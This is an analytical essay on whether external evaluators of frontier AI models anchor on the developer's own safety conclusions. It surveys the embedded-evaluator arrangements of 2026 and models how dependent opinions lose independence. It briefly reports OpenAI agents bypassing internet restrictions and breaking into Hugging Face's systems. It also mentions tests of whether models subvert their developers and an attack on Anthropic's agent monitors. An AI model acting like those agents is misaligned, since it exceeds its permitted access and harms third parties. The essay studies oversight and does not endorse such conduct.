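# Do external AI evaluators anchor on the developer's own safety conclusions?

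## What do external evaluators see before they test an AI model?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities. They check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it might work covertly against the people who run it. Then they decide, mostly on their own evidence, whether the model is safe enough to use and sell. External evaluators are people or organisations outside the developer who check part of this work by testing the model or reviewing the developer's safety claims. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), SecureBio and Transluce are nonprofit evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and a few evaluators are commercial firms. Governments, customers and the public may treat an evaluator's agreement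 as a second opinion. How much that opinion adds depends partly on how much the developer's conclusions had already influenced the evaluator, which in turn depends on what the evaluator read and when.

The developer's view reaches an evaluator mainly through documents. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, giving its tests, results and safety conclusions. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose, with the evidence for it. A safety case is a more formal, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. All three rely on a threat model, an account of who or what could cause which harm, and how (for example, an amateur who follows a chatbot's instructions through a laboratory protocol, or a model that sabotages its own developer's research). They also depend on elicitation, the prompting,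 tools and training that bring out the most a model can do in a test. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. A prior conclusion is the developer's own verdict on a model's safety, if that verdict comes before the external evaluator reports.

### Four kinds of engagement

METR's list of its publications, which runs to 5 November 2026, includes all the main kinds of engagement: tests of a model before release, a review of a developer's methods, reviews of risk reports, and work inside a developer's offices.

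Most third-party evaluations so far have been run through an API (application programming interface), which lets the evaluator's software send the model tasks and receive its output, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The evaluator sees the model's answers and sometimes its chain of thought, the working text it produces before answering. What else the evaluator sees varies a good deal. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, time for testing, and information about the model, which can include details of the training data, the safeguards and the developer's internal test results. Evaluators often get little access, time or information. For example, Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deceptive behaviour,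 and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Until recently, external evaluators often tested the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model) shortly before public release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes. OpenAI says it began supporting outside tests of earlier checkpoints with the launch of GPT-4, and describes independent lab work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. An evaluator testing a model before release may know little of what the developer has concluded, since the system card comes out with the model and may not be finished while the test runs. This is an unintended result of limited access, and the developer can change it at any time by sharing its internal results. The developer can also decline the test altogether. Ticong's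 *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic did so when it kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before release.

In a review of methods, the evaluator examines how the developer tests. METR did this in 2025 for gpt-oss, a model whose trained parameters OpenAI released for anyone to download. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, says such a reviewer needs the test specifications, the theoretical reasons for choosing the tests, the scoring rules and the statistical methods. The Forum considers these reviews most valuable early, while the developer can still change the design. At that stage, a reviewer sees what the developer thinks should be measured before there are results, and possibly before anyone at the company has settled on a conclusion.

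Reviewers of a risk report see the developer's conclusion at or near the start, because the developer has already finished its argument. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, about two months or more after Anthropic had written its conclusions. Reviewers may also see much more than the text. For a pilot report in 2025, METR also drew on internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

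The newest kind of external evaluator is the embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they knew to be unreliable. Even so, embedded evaluators have access to logs, staff and internal documents during development, and they hear the staff's opinions every day.

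### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum sorts these engagements into three groups by function. Its scheme shows why some evaluators could never avoid seeing the developer's conclusion.

Supplementation means providing expertise or capacity that the developer lacks, for instance by designing a test in a specialised field. The evaluator helps produce evidence for a claim more than it judges one. Robustness means examining the developer's safety claims with different methods, which the evaluator develops or selects. This includes adversarial testing, where outsiders try to get past a model's safeguards. Confirmation means checking how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether its conclusions follow.

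Confirmation covers three activities, which require the evaluator to know different amounts. To replicate the developer's tests, the evaluator needs the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model, but not the original score. In practice, evaluators learn the score anyway. The Forum observes that assessors seldom rerun everything and more often pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. If a developer asks an evaluator to repeat a test because the model scored just below the danger threshold, the evaluator knows the earlier score and which side of the threshold the developer wants it to stay on. To review the methodology, the evaluator needs the test design and its justification, but not the results.

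In a holistic review, which includes the analysis of safety cases, the reviewer has to read the developer's claim first. The reviewer takes a claim such as "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development" and traces the reasoning back through its assumptions to the test data. The Forum wants reviewers to catch errors in that reasoning, such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, using only the helpful data, arguing in a circle, and overestimating an adversary's limits. It also wants reviewers to be independent enough to challenge embedded assumptions. Yet it recommends repeated feedback between reviewer and developer during the review, which gives the developer many chances to explain why an assumption is reasonable. Some of these assumptions will be reasonable, but the reviewer has to avoid accepting an explanation just because it has become familiar.

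The Forum thinks targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, and it suggests adding robustness work for models nearer the threshold. Some of the newest embedded work nevertheless takes the form of confirmation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators set out to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows that design. Its researchers will assess four claims from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026): that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Stating a claim in order to try to disprove it is respectable scientific practice,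 and a claim offered for testing is weaker than a verdict already reached, but the evaluators still see the answers OpenAI would hope for before they begin.

### The conclusion, the framing and the raw results

To say that an evaluator "saw the developer's work" runs together three things that a developer could hand over separately.

The conclusion is the developer's verdict that, for example, the model falls below the threshold or the remaining risk is acceptable. The framing is the developer's choice of which threats to consider and what counts as a failure. The raw results are the transcripts, scores and logs the developer reasoned from. In a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, the conclusion might be that it gives an amateur no meaningful assistance. The framing would be the decision to focus on amateurs rather than trained biologists, to treat laboratory work as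 the main obstacle, and to treat a certain score on questions about laboratory protocols as a sign of danger. The raw results would be the model's individual answers to those questions.

An evaluator can read and grade the model's answers without knowing the developer's verdict. The framing is harder to leave out because it determines which answers exist. If the developer never tested the model with trained biologists, the transcripts won't show what they could have done with it. An evaluator who rejects the developer's conclusion may still use the developer's framing without noticing, and argue about whether the score was too high on a test that measured the wrong thing. Designing an open-ended test may avoid this, but only if the brief allows a different threat model. The case for showing evaluators the raw results is the strongest because they are the most direct evidence, although someone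 at the company has usually chosen which results to send.

The worry about the conclusion is that it will anchor the evaluator. In psychology, anchoring means that a value or verdict seen earlier pulls a later judgement further than the evidence behind it warrants. If a developer ran a thousand well-designed trials of a dangerous capability and the model failed them all, an evaluator who reads this and lowers her estimate of the danger is reasoning properly. Anchoring is any further change she makes because she saw the developer's figure first.

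Besides anchoring, three related problems can lead an evaluator to agree with a developer. Confirmation bias means seeking and weighing evidence in favour of a belief one already holds, whatever its source. Conformity means going along with other people's stated view because disagreeing is uncomfortable or risky. Financial capture occurs when dependence on the developer for money, or for something as valuable, biases an evaluator's judgement. In AI evaluation, that something is often access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays and what the public learns. A remedy for one of these problems may leave the others in place, so an evaluator with a guaranteed income and no fear of the developer can still anchor on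 a number.

### Access in late 2026

Evaluators' access changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI models had bypassed restrictions on their internet access during internal testing and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators whether or not others followed. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. On 18 September more than a hundred researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and not be owned by a developer. They also asked each company to embed several organisations and let them share how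 their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff.

Publication rights became contentious. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had spoken of editorial independence. Reuters then reported, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full texts. It said that it redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose when major redactions had been made.

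METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident after comments from OpenAI. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, but admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had shaped some of their drafting decisions. Such pressure affects what evaluators write after they have formed a view, so full editorial freedom would not remove any earlier influence on the view itself.

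Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

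Evaluators fall into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier.

The French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks (the risks that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). It also reports that METR keeps the team apart from the rest of the organisation, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work. This separation protects Anthropic's confidential information but does not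 shield the team from Anthropic's opinions, and the open sharing makes the team more likely to hear them. METR had also already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Six Apollo researchers will work at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December, in which Transluce staff will review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations and safety case documents, along with many transcripts. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment and states that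 its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that OpenAI's assessors could talk only to approved staff and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to others. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected to OpenAI's power to approve team members and to set different terms for each organisation. In early December Amodei published a second essay, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, summarises as a five-part plan for AI legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had already taken.

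Developers also have some duties beyond their own promises. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds detail to the EU's AI Act for companies that sign the Code. Under Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted in Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments. The Code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time, but doesn't specify how much. The US state of Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028.

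### Whether any of these terms sets the order of disclosure

None of the published terms described above specifies what evaluators should read first. Transluce's terms cover access, payment, the choice of staff, escalation of disputes and publication. The press accounts of Anthropic's terms cover what evaluators may see and what they may print. The protocol in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has headings for scope, the on-site environment, disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication, but none for sequence. The duty in Appendix 3.5, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, specifies who must do the testing but not what they read first.

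Apollo's programme comes closest to a sequence, examining its four claims in two stages. For the first stage, OpenAI will supply models, training data, evaluation results, monitoring records and researchers to explain them. The stages divide up the work but do not require OpenAI to withhold its view of a claim until Apollo has recorded its own.

Reformers have not asked for such a rule either. Charnock and colleagues examine seven design questions for embedded work, and the one about timing is whether assessments should take place when the developer chooses, periodically, in response to events or unannounced. They recommend that evaluators see as much as employees who do similar work, so that they can weigh all the relevant information. The case for this is strong, since inside knowledge helps evaluators find what they would miss when testing through an API. But the best-equipped evaluators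 will then also be the most exposed to the developer's conclusions.

An evaluator could still run its own tests and record the results before reading the developer's safety case. Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests on the OpenAI models it can access, and nothing in its published terms prevents it from using them first. But nothing requires it to, and readers of the final report wouldn't know which came first unless Transluce told them.

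## When does a second opinion stop being independent?

An evaluator who reads a developer's safety case before testing the model usually has good reason to let it influence her. The developer may have studied the model for months, with more computing power and fuller access than she will get, so ignoring that work would usually make her estimate worse. But the people who want her opinion already have the developer's. They want her to catch the developer's mistakes, and the more her answer depends on the developer's, the less likely she is to catch them.

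A second opinion is independent of the first if their errors are unrelated. An opinion that isn't independent can still be very accurate. For example, a watch that its owner sets by the station clock every morning may keep excellent time, but the owner can't use it to check whether the station clock is slow.

### A simple model of an anchored evaluator

Suppose the question is how many percentage points a model adds to an amateur's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory protocol. Call the developer's estimate D, and let E be the estimate that the evaluator would reach from her own tests alone. Her report, R, is a weighted average of the two:

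R = wD + (1 − w)E

The weight w is 0 for a "blind" evaluator, who hasn't seen the developer's figure, and 1 for an evaluator who simply repeats it. If the developer's estimate is 2 points, her own tests point to 12 and w is 0.4, she reports 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 12 = 8. That is four times the developer's figure, and she may well think of herself as a tough critic, though she has given up four of the ten points between them. (Psychologists have measured the weight people give to advice; 0.4 is only a convenient value here.)

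To work out how accurate such reports are, we can treat every estimate as the truth plus an error. The developer's error has a random part, d, and perhaps also a bias, b, which is a constant tendency to be too high or too low. Each evaluator's own error, e, is purely random. We choose units so that d and e both have a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared size of a random error), and assume that the random errors are independent of one another. The error in one evaluator's report is then w(b + d) + (1 − w)e.

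Now average the reports of k evaluators who have all read the same developer's work. Their own errors partly cancel, and the variance of the average of those errors falls to 1/k. The developer's error is the same in every report, so averaging does nothing to it. Since multiplying an error by a number multiplies its variance by the square of that number, the average report has

error variance = w² + (1 − w)²/k, and remaining bias = wb.

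When w is 0.4, the first term is 0.16 and the second is 0.36/k. Assuming the developer is unbiased, the table compares such a panel with a blind one, whose variance is 1/k.

| Evaluators | Variance, anchored panel | Variance, blind panel | Blind evaluators that would match the anchored panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.232 | 0.20 | 4.3 |
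| 10 | 0.196 | 0.10 | 5.1 |
| No limit | 0.16 | 0 | 6.25 |

One anchored evaluator is much more accurate than one blind evaluator, because her report combines two sources of information. Four anchored evaluators are as accurate as four blind ones, and five anchored evaluators are less accurate than five blind ones. No matter how many more join, the anchored panel is never more accurate than 1/w² = 6.25 blind evaluators. In general, the two panels are equally accurate when each has 2/w − 1 evaluators, so with a weight of 0.2 they would tie at nine evaluators each, and the limit would be 25 blind evaluators.

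This can happen even when everyone reasons well, because w includes the influence that the developer's evidence warrants as well as any anchoring. If D and E are equally reliable and neither is biased, the most accurate weight for a single evaluator is 0.5, and an evaluator who uses 0.4 gives the developer's estimate slightly too little weight. If the developer's estimate has only a quarter of the variance of hers, the best weight is 0.8. So the better the developer's work is, the more a sensible evaluator will follow it, and the less her report will reflect her own evidence.

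If the developer's estimate D is too low by one unit on average, every anchored report is too low by 0.4 on average, and so is the mean of a hundred of them. If we count the squared bias as part of the error, the anchored and blind panels are equally accurate at two evaluators each, instead of four. One anchored evaluator is still more accurate than one blind evaluator until the developer's bias exceeds about 1.7 units, which is larger than the typical random error. An evaluator who works alone and wants only to be close to the truth can therefore justify giving some weight to a developer she doesn't entirely trust.

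### What the reader already has

The comparison so far favors the anchored evaluator because it assumes that readers have only her report, when they usually have the system card too. A reader who averages the developer's estimate with one blind estimate gets a variance of 0.5, slightly better than the 0.52 of the anchored report alone. A reader who averages the developer's estimate with the anchored report unknowingly counts the developer's evidence twice. The result is 70% developer and 30% evaluator, with a variance of 0.58.

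The gap widens with more evaluators. Averaging the developer's estimate equally with four blind estimates gives a variance of 0.20. With four anchored reports, the variance is about 0.33, but a reader who assumed all five sources were independent would still believe it was 0.20. Engineers face the same problem when they combine estimates across networks. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a paper on multiplying AI agents without multiplying evidence, cites work by McLaughlin, Evans and Krishnamurthy on how an estimate can return to its source as part of another estimate. Anyone who treats the returning estimate as new counts some observations more than once and becomes overconfident.

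In principle, a reader who knows w and D can recover the evaluator's own estimate by rearranging the first equation: E = (R − wD)/(1 − w). In the laboratory example, that gives (8 − 0.8)/0.6 = 12. But even the evaluator probably doesn't know w. A reader who guessed 0.2 would recover an estimate of 9.5 points, and one who guessed 0.6 would get 17. The calculation also assumes that the developer's work affected only how she combined the figures. If it changed which tests she ran, E itself would be different, and the equation couldn't recover the estimate she would have made without seeing the developer's work.

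Anchoring also makes disagreement look smaller. The evaluator's own tests gave a figure ten points above the developer's, but she reported one only six points above. A regulator who investigated every gap of more than eight points would have looked into a report written without seeing the developer's figure, but would let the anchored one pass.

### Accurate individuals and a worse average

Forecasters show the same trade-off between the individual and the group. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied Estimize.com, a website where analysts, students and other users forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Before entering a forecast, users could open a page that showed past earnings, the current average forecast and other users' forecasts. In 2,147 sets of forecasts from 2012 to 2015, looking at the page made individual forecasts more accurate but the group's average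 less accurate. Users who looked gave less weight to what they knew privately, so the average left out useful information, and errors in early forecasts tended to persist.

But users had chosen whether to look, and perhaps those with little information of their own looked more often. So Da and Huang ran an experiment with the website in 2015. They hid the page for randomly selected companies from randomly selected users, then matched each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by another user who could see the page. The blind forecasts were less accurate individually, but their average was more accurate. The website then restored the page and let the blind forecasters revise. Of the 13 companies in the pilot, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one.

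Estimize switched to blind forecasting for everyone in November 2015. Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) reports that the site's average estimate beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time when users could see one another's estimates and 64% of the time when they couldn't.

Because of the random assignment, this is good evidence that exposure can improve each judge's accuracy and still harm the group's. It applies less well to AI evaluation in one respect, which is that fewer judges examine each question. About 16 users contributed to a typical set of Estimize forecasts, whereas OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 covered four organisations, which will mostly examine different things. When only one or two evaluators examine a question, averaging can cancel few separate errors, so the argument for blinding them depends more on the developer's possible bias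 and on the risk that readers will count the same evidence twice.

### The ceiling on a panel's worth

The ceiling of 6.25 evaluators is a special case of an older result in decision analysis. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. For J equally accurate experts whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the equivalent number is

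n = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ].

As J grows, n rises toward an upper bound of 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler called such bounds "remarkably low". At a correlation of 0.5, for example, a panel of any size is worth at most two independent experts.

The formula applies to the anchored evaluators. Each evaluator's error has a variance of 0.52, of which 0.16 comes from the developer's error, which they all share. The errors of any two evaluators therefore have a correlation of about 0.31. At that correlation, the formula caps the panel's value at that of 3.25 independent evaluators, each as accurate as an anchored one. Each of those is worth 1.92 blind evaluators, so the cap is again 6.25 blind evaluators.

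Later work reached similar conclusions with other methods. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derived the same 1/ρ limit for experts who state probabilities. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, explained geometrically the surprising finding that an extra expert whose opinions correlate with the others' usually adds very little. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) found that averaging more forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters brought sharply diminishing gains.

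### What an evaluator's agreement is worth

Governments and customers often want to know only whether the evaluator agrees that the model is safe. Her agreement is weaker evidence of safety the more often she would also have agreed if the model had been unsafe. The rates below are illustrative guesses.

If developers declare 1,000 models safe and 100 of them are unsafe, a model the developer has declared safe has a 10% chance of being unsafe. A blind evaluator who passes 20% of the unsafe models and 90% of the safe ones will pass 20 unsafe and 810 safe models. A model she passes therefore has a 20 in 830 chance of being unsafe, or about 2.4%.

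Suppose that knowing the developer's verdict makes her readier to pass every model, and the rates at which she passes unsafe and safe models rise to 50% and 95%. She then passes 50 unsafe and 855 safe models, so a model she passes has about a 5.5% chance of being unsafe, down from 10% before her evaluation. But a reader who mistakes her for a blind evaluator will underestimate the remaining risk by more than half.

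The anchored evaluator also raises fewer false alarms, failing 45 safe models where the blind evaluator fails 90. A developer could prefer her in good faith for that reason. Her objections also deserve slightly more attention, because 53% of the models she fails are unsafe, compared with 47% for the blind evaluator. However, she misses 50 unsafe models instead of 20.

The ratio between the two pass rates determines how much a reader learns from an evaluator's agreement. For the blind evaluator it is 90 to 20, or 4.5, and for the anchored one it is 95 to 50, or 1.9. If an evaluator would pass safe and unsafe models equally often, the ratio is 1 and her agreement adds nothing, even if she sometimes disagrees with the developer. The philosopher Barnett says that in the extreme case, where an observer could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers would agree, their shared belief is worth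 only as much as one thinker's belief alone.

A second opinion can still add evidence when it isn't independent of the first. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that what he calls the non-independence principle, on which such an opinion should carry no extra weight, is not true in general. The anchored evaluator above supports his view, since her agreement still nearly halves the risk.

Some influence from the developer could make an evaluator's agreement more informative. If the developer's documents helped her avoid misreading harmless results, she might pass 99% of safe models and still only 20% of unsafe ones, and her agreement would leave a 2.2% risk that the model is unsafe. If the documents also showed her where to look for trouble, she might pass 95% of safe models and just 10% of unsafe ones, and the risk would fall to about 1.2%. This is the strongest reason for giving evaluators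 wide access. Whether it outweighs the anchoring depends on whether the documents help evaluators find more flaws than they cause them to overlook.

A second evaluator helps in either case. If two blind evaluators pass the same model, the risk falls to about 0.5%. If two anchored evaluators pass it, the risk falls only to 3.0%, which is higher than after a pass from one blind evaluator. Both figures assume that the two evaluators make independent mistakes, apart from any influence the developer's verdict has on both. A second evaluator who has read the first one's report may follow that too.

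### Errors that blind evaluators share

Evaluators who haven't seen the developer's conclusion can still make the same mistakes, because they may use the same public test of biological knowledge or prompt the model in the same ineffective way. An unsafe model that passes the first evaluation will then probably pass the second, so the risk after both evaluators agree may still be close to the 2.4% that one could have achieved alone.

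Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* presents a mathematical model of why experts' opinions resemble each other. Each expert in the model sees a set of cues, such as medical test results, and forms an opinion by weighting them, with some random error. Opinions become more alike when there are more cues, when experts weight them similarly, which common training encourages, and especially when the cues are themselves correlated. For AI evaluators, the cues would be transcripts and test scores. Evaluators who examine the same scores by the same methods can therefore reach the same wrong answer without communicating.

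Correlations among experts are often high. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated yearly advertising sales, each from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between two judges was 0.60, and other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. With a correlation of 0.60, Clemen and Winkler's formula makes the 13 judges equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. This probably overstates how much error they share, because the correlations are between the judges' estimates, and good judges also agree when they are right.

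AI judges can have the same weakness. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) reports Kohli's (2026) finding that nine language models from seven model families provided about two independent votes' worth of information on three sets of language-reasoning questions. The ratio applies only to those models and tasks, but it is a warning for evaluators who hand transcripts to AI agents, as METR and Redwood did in their investigation at OpenAI. Even if two organisations keep their staff apart, their AI judges may make the same mistakes.

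Blinding helps less when evaluators share errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, a blind panel of any size is worth at most five independent evaluators. A panel that puts a weight of 0.4 on the developer's estimate is worth at most 4.3, so blinding gains less than one evaluator. If the correlation is above 0.25, the anchored panel is more accurate than the blind one at every size, because the developer's estimate adds information the evaluators lack. This holds only if the developer is unbiased and doesn't share the evaluators' errors. A reader with the system card could get the same benefit by including the published estimate in a blind panel's average.

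Wrongly assuming that advisers are independent does the most damage when they all agree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) includes a simulation of panels in which each adviser is right 70% of the time. If 14 advisers err independently, they are all wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 in the hidden variable that drives their answers, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, or roughly 10,000 times as often. With a correlation of 0.5, it happens about once in 67. The panels are synthetic, so these rates don't predict how often real evaluators would all be wrong.

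Anyone choosing a second or third evaluator therefore has to consider how closely each candidate's judgments correlate with the other evaluators', as well as the candidate's record. Broomell and Budescu describe a result by Hogarth that adding experts helps more if they lower the group's average correlation than if they have the best individual records. An evaluator who designs her own tests around a different threat model might add more than a slightly more skilled one who repeats the existing tests. But a low correlation doesn't prove quality, because a careless evaluator's random mistakes also lower it.

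## How strongly does an answer seen first pull a judgement?

The examples above gave the developer's estimate a weight w of 0.4 for convenience. Psychologists have run experiments since the 1970s that allow a better guess. Typically, two groups judge the same thing after seeing different numbers. The anchoring index is the gap between the groups' answers divided by the gap between the numbers. It is 0 if people ignore the number they saw and 1 if their answers move as far as the number does. The index also estimates w, because if the developer's estimate rises by 10 points and the evaluator's own evidence stays the same, her report rises by 10w points.

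### The wheel of fortune

In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations countries were African. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100, and asked whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. The estimates differed by 20 points and the wheel numbers by 55, which gives an anchoring index of 20/55, or 0.36. It should have been 0, because the wheel's number was irrelevant to the question. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

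Tversky and Kahneman described this experiment in one paragraph and gave no sample size, so later tests matter more than usual. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reported the results of the Many Labs project, in which 36 groups totalling 6,344 people took the same set of psychological tests. To test anchoring, the project repeated a 1995 experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman instead of the wheel experiment. Participants estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States, each time after seeing a figure that was clearly too high or too low.

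The effect was statistically significant in all 36 groups on all four questions. Its size ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, depending on the question. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.17 means that about 88% of the people who saw the high figure answered above the average of those who saw the low one. The 1995 experiment had an effect of 0.93, but its design was different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The replication is excellent evidence that figures seen first move people's estimates. It is weaker evidence that worthless figures do, because it skipped the question about whether the true value was higher or lower and just supplied the anchoring information, which some participants may have taken as a hint.

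*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, found an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations between judgements made after high and low anchors. The average remains large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. But chance doesn't explain about 94% of the variation between results, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular task.

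Anchoring is weak or absent when people merely happen to see a number. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* discusses failed attempts to reproduce the effect, and notes that Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020. Anchoring seems to depend on comparing the number with the thing being judged. Reviewers of risk reports may therefore be prone to it, because their job is to decide whether the developer's estimate is too low.

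Most of these questions are trivia, but anchors can also shift people's estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. In the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous describes surveys he gave to more than 2,000 people between 1985 and 1987. He first asked some of them whether the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was above or below 1%, and asked others the same question with 90% or 99%. Compared with people who saw no number, those who saw 1% then gave lower estimates, and those who saw 90% or 99% gave higher ones. The effect did not appear to depend on how much respondents knew or worried about nuclear war.

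### Estate agents and judges

In an experiment described by Plous, Northcraft and Neale (1987) tested whether experts do better in their own field. They sent estate agents to value a house in Tucson, Arizona, officially appraised at $135,000. The agents had twenty minutes to look round and received a ten-page packet with details of the house, recent sales nearby and other houses on the market. The packets were identical except for the listing price, which was $119,900, $129,900, $139,900 or $149,900.

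The agents' average valuations, from the lowest listing price to the highest, were $114,204, $126,772, $125,041 and $128,754. The highest listing price was $30,000 above the lowest and raised the average valuation by $14,550, an index of 0.49. Most of that increase came between the two lowest listing prices. Over the remaining $20,000, valuations rose by only about $2,000, an index of 0.1. The 0.49 is a rough estimate because the experiment included only dozens of agents. But a second house gave similar results, and a later field experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, reports an index of 0.67 for agents.

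A listing price carries some information about what a house is worth, so an agent can reasonably give it some weight. But the agents didn't seem to know they were doing this, which is more worrying. When the researchers asked them for the top three considerations behind their valuations, only about one in ten mentioned the listing price.

In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested whether an anchor affects judgement even when it carries no information. In one experiment, German judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They also read a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was random. Those who read the higher demand gave longer sentences. In another experiment, junior lawyers determined the demand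 by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give the same two numbers. The lawyers who threw the higher number gave longer sentences, although 79% of all participants said the demand was irrelevant to their decision.

In a related experiment, a computer science student played the prosecutor in a rape case and demanded a sentence of either 12 or 34 months. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer. Dividing that difference by the 22 months between the demands gives an anchoring index of about 0.36.

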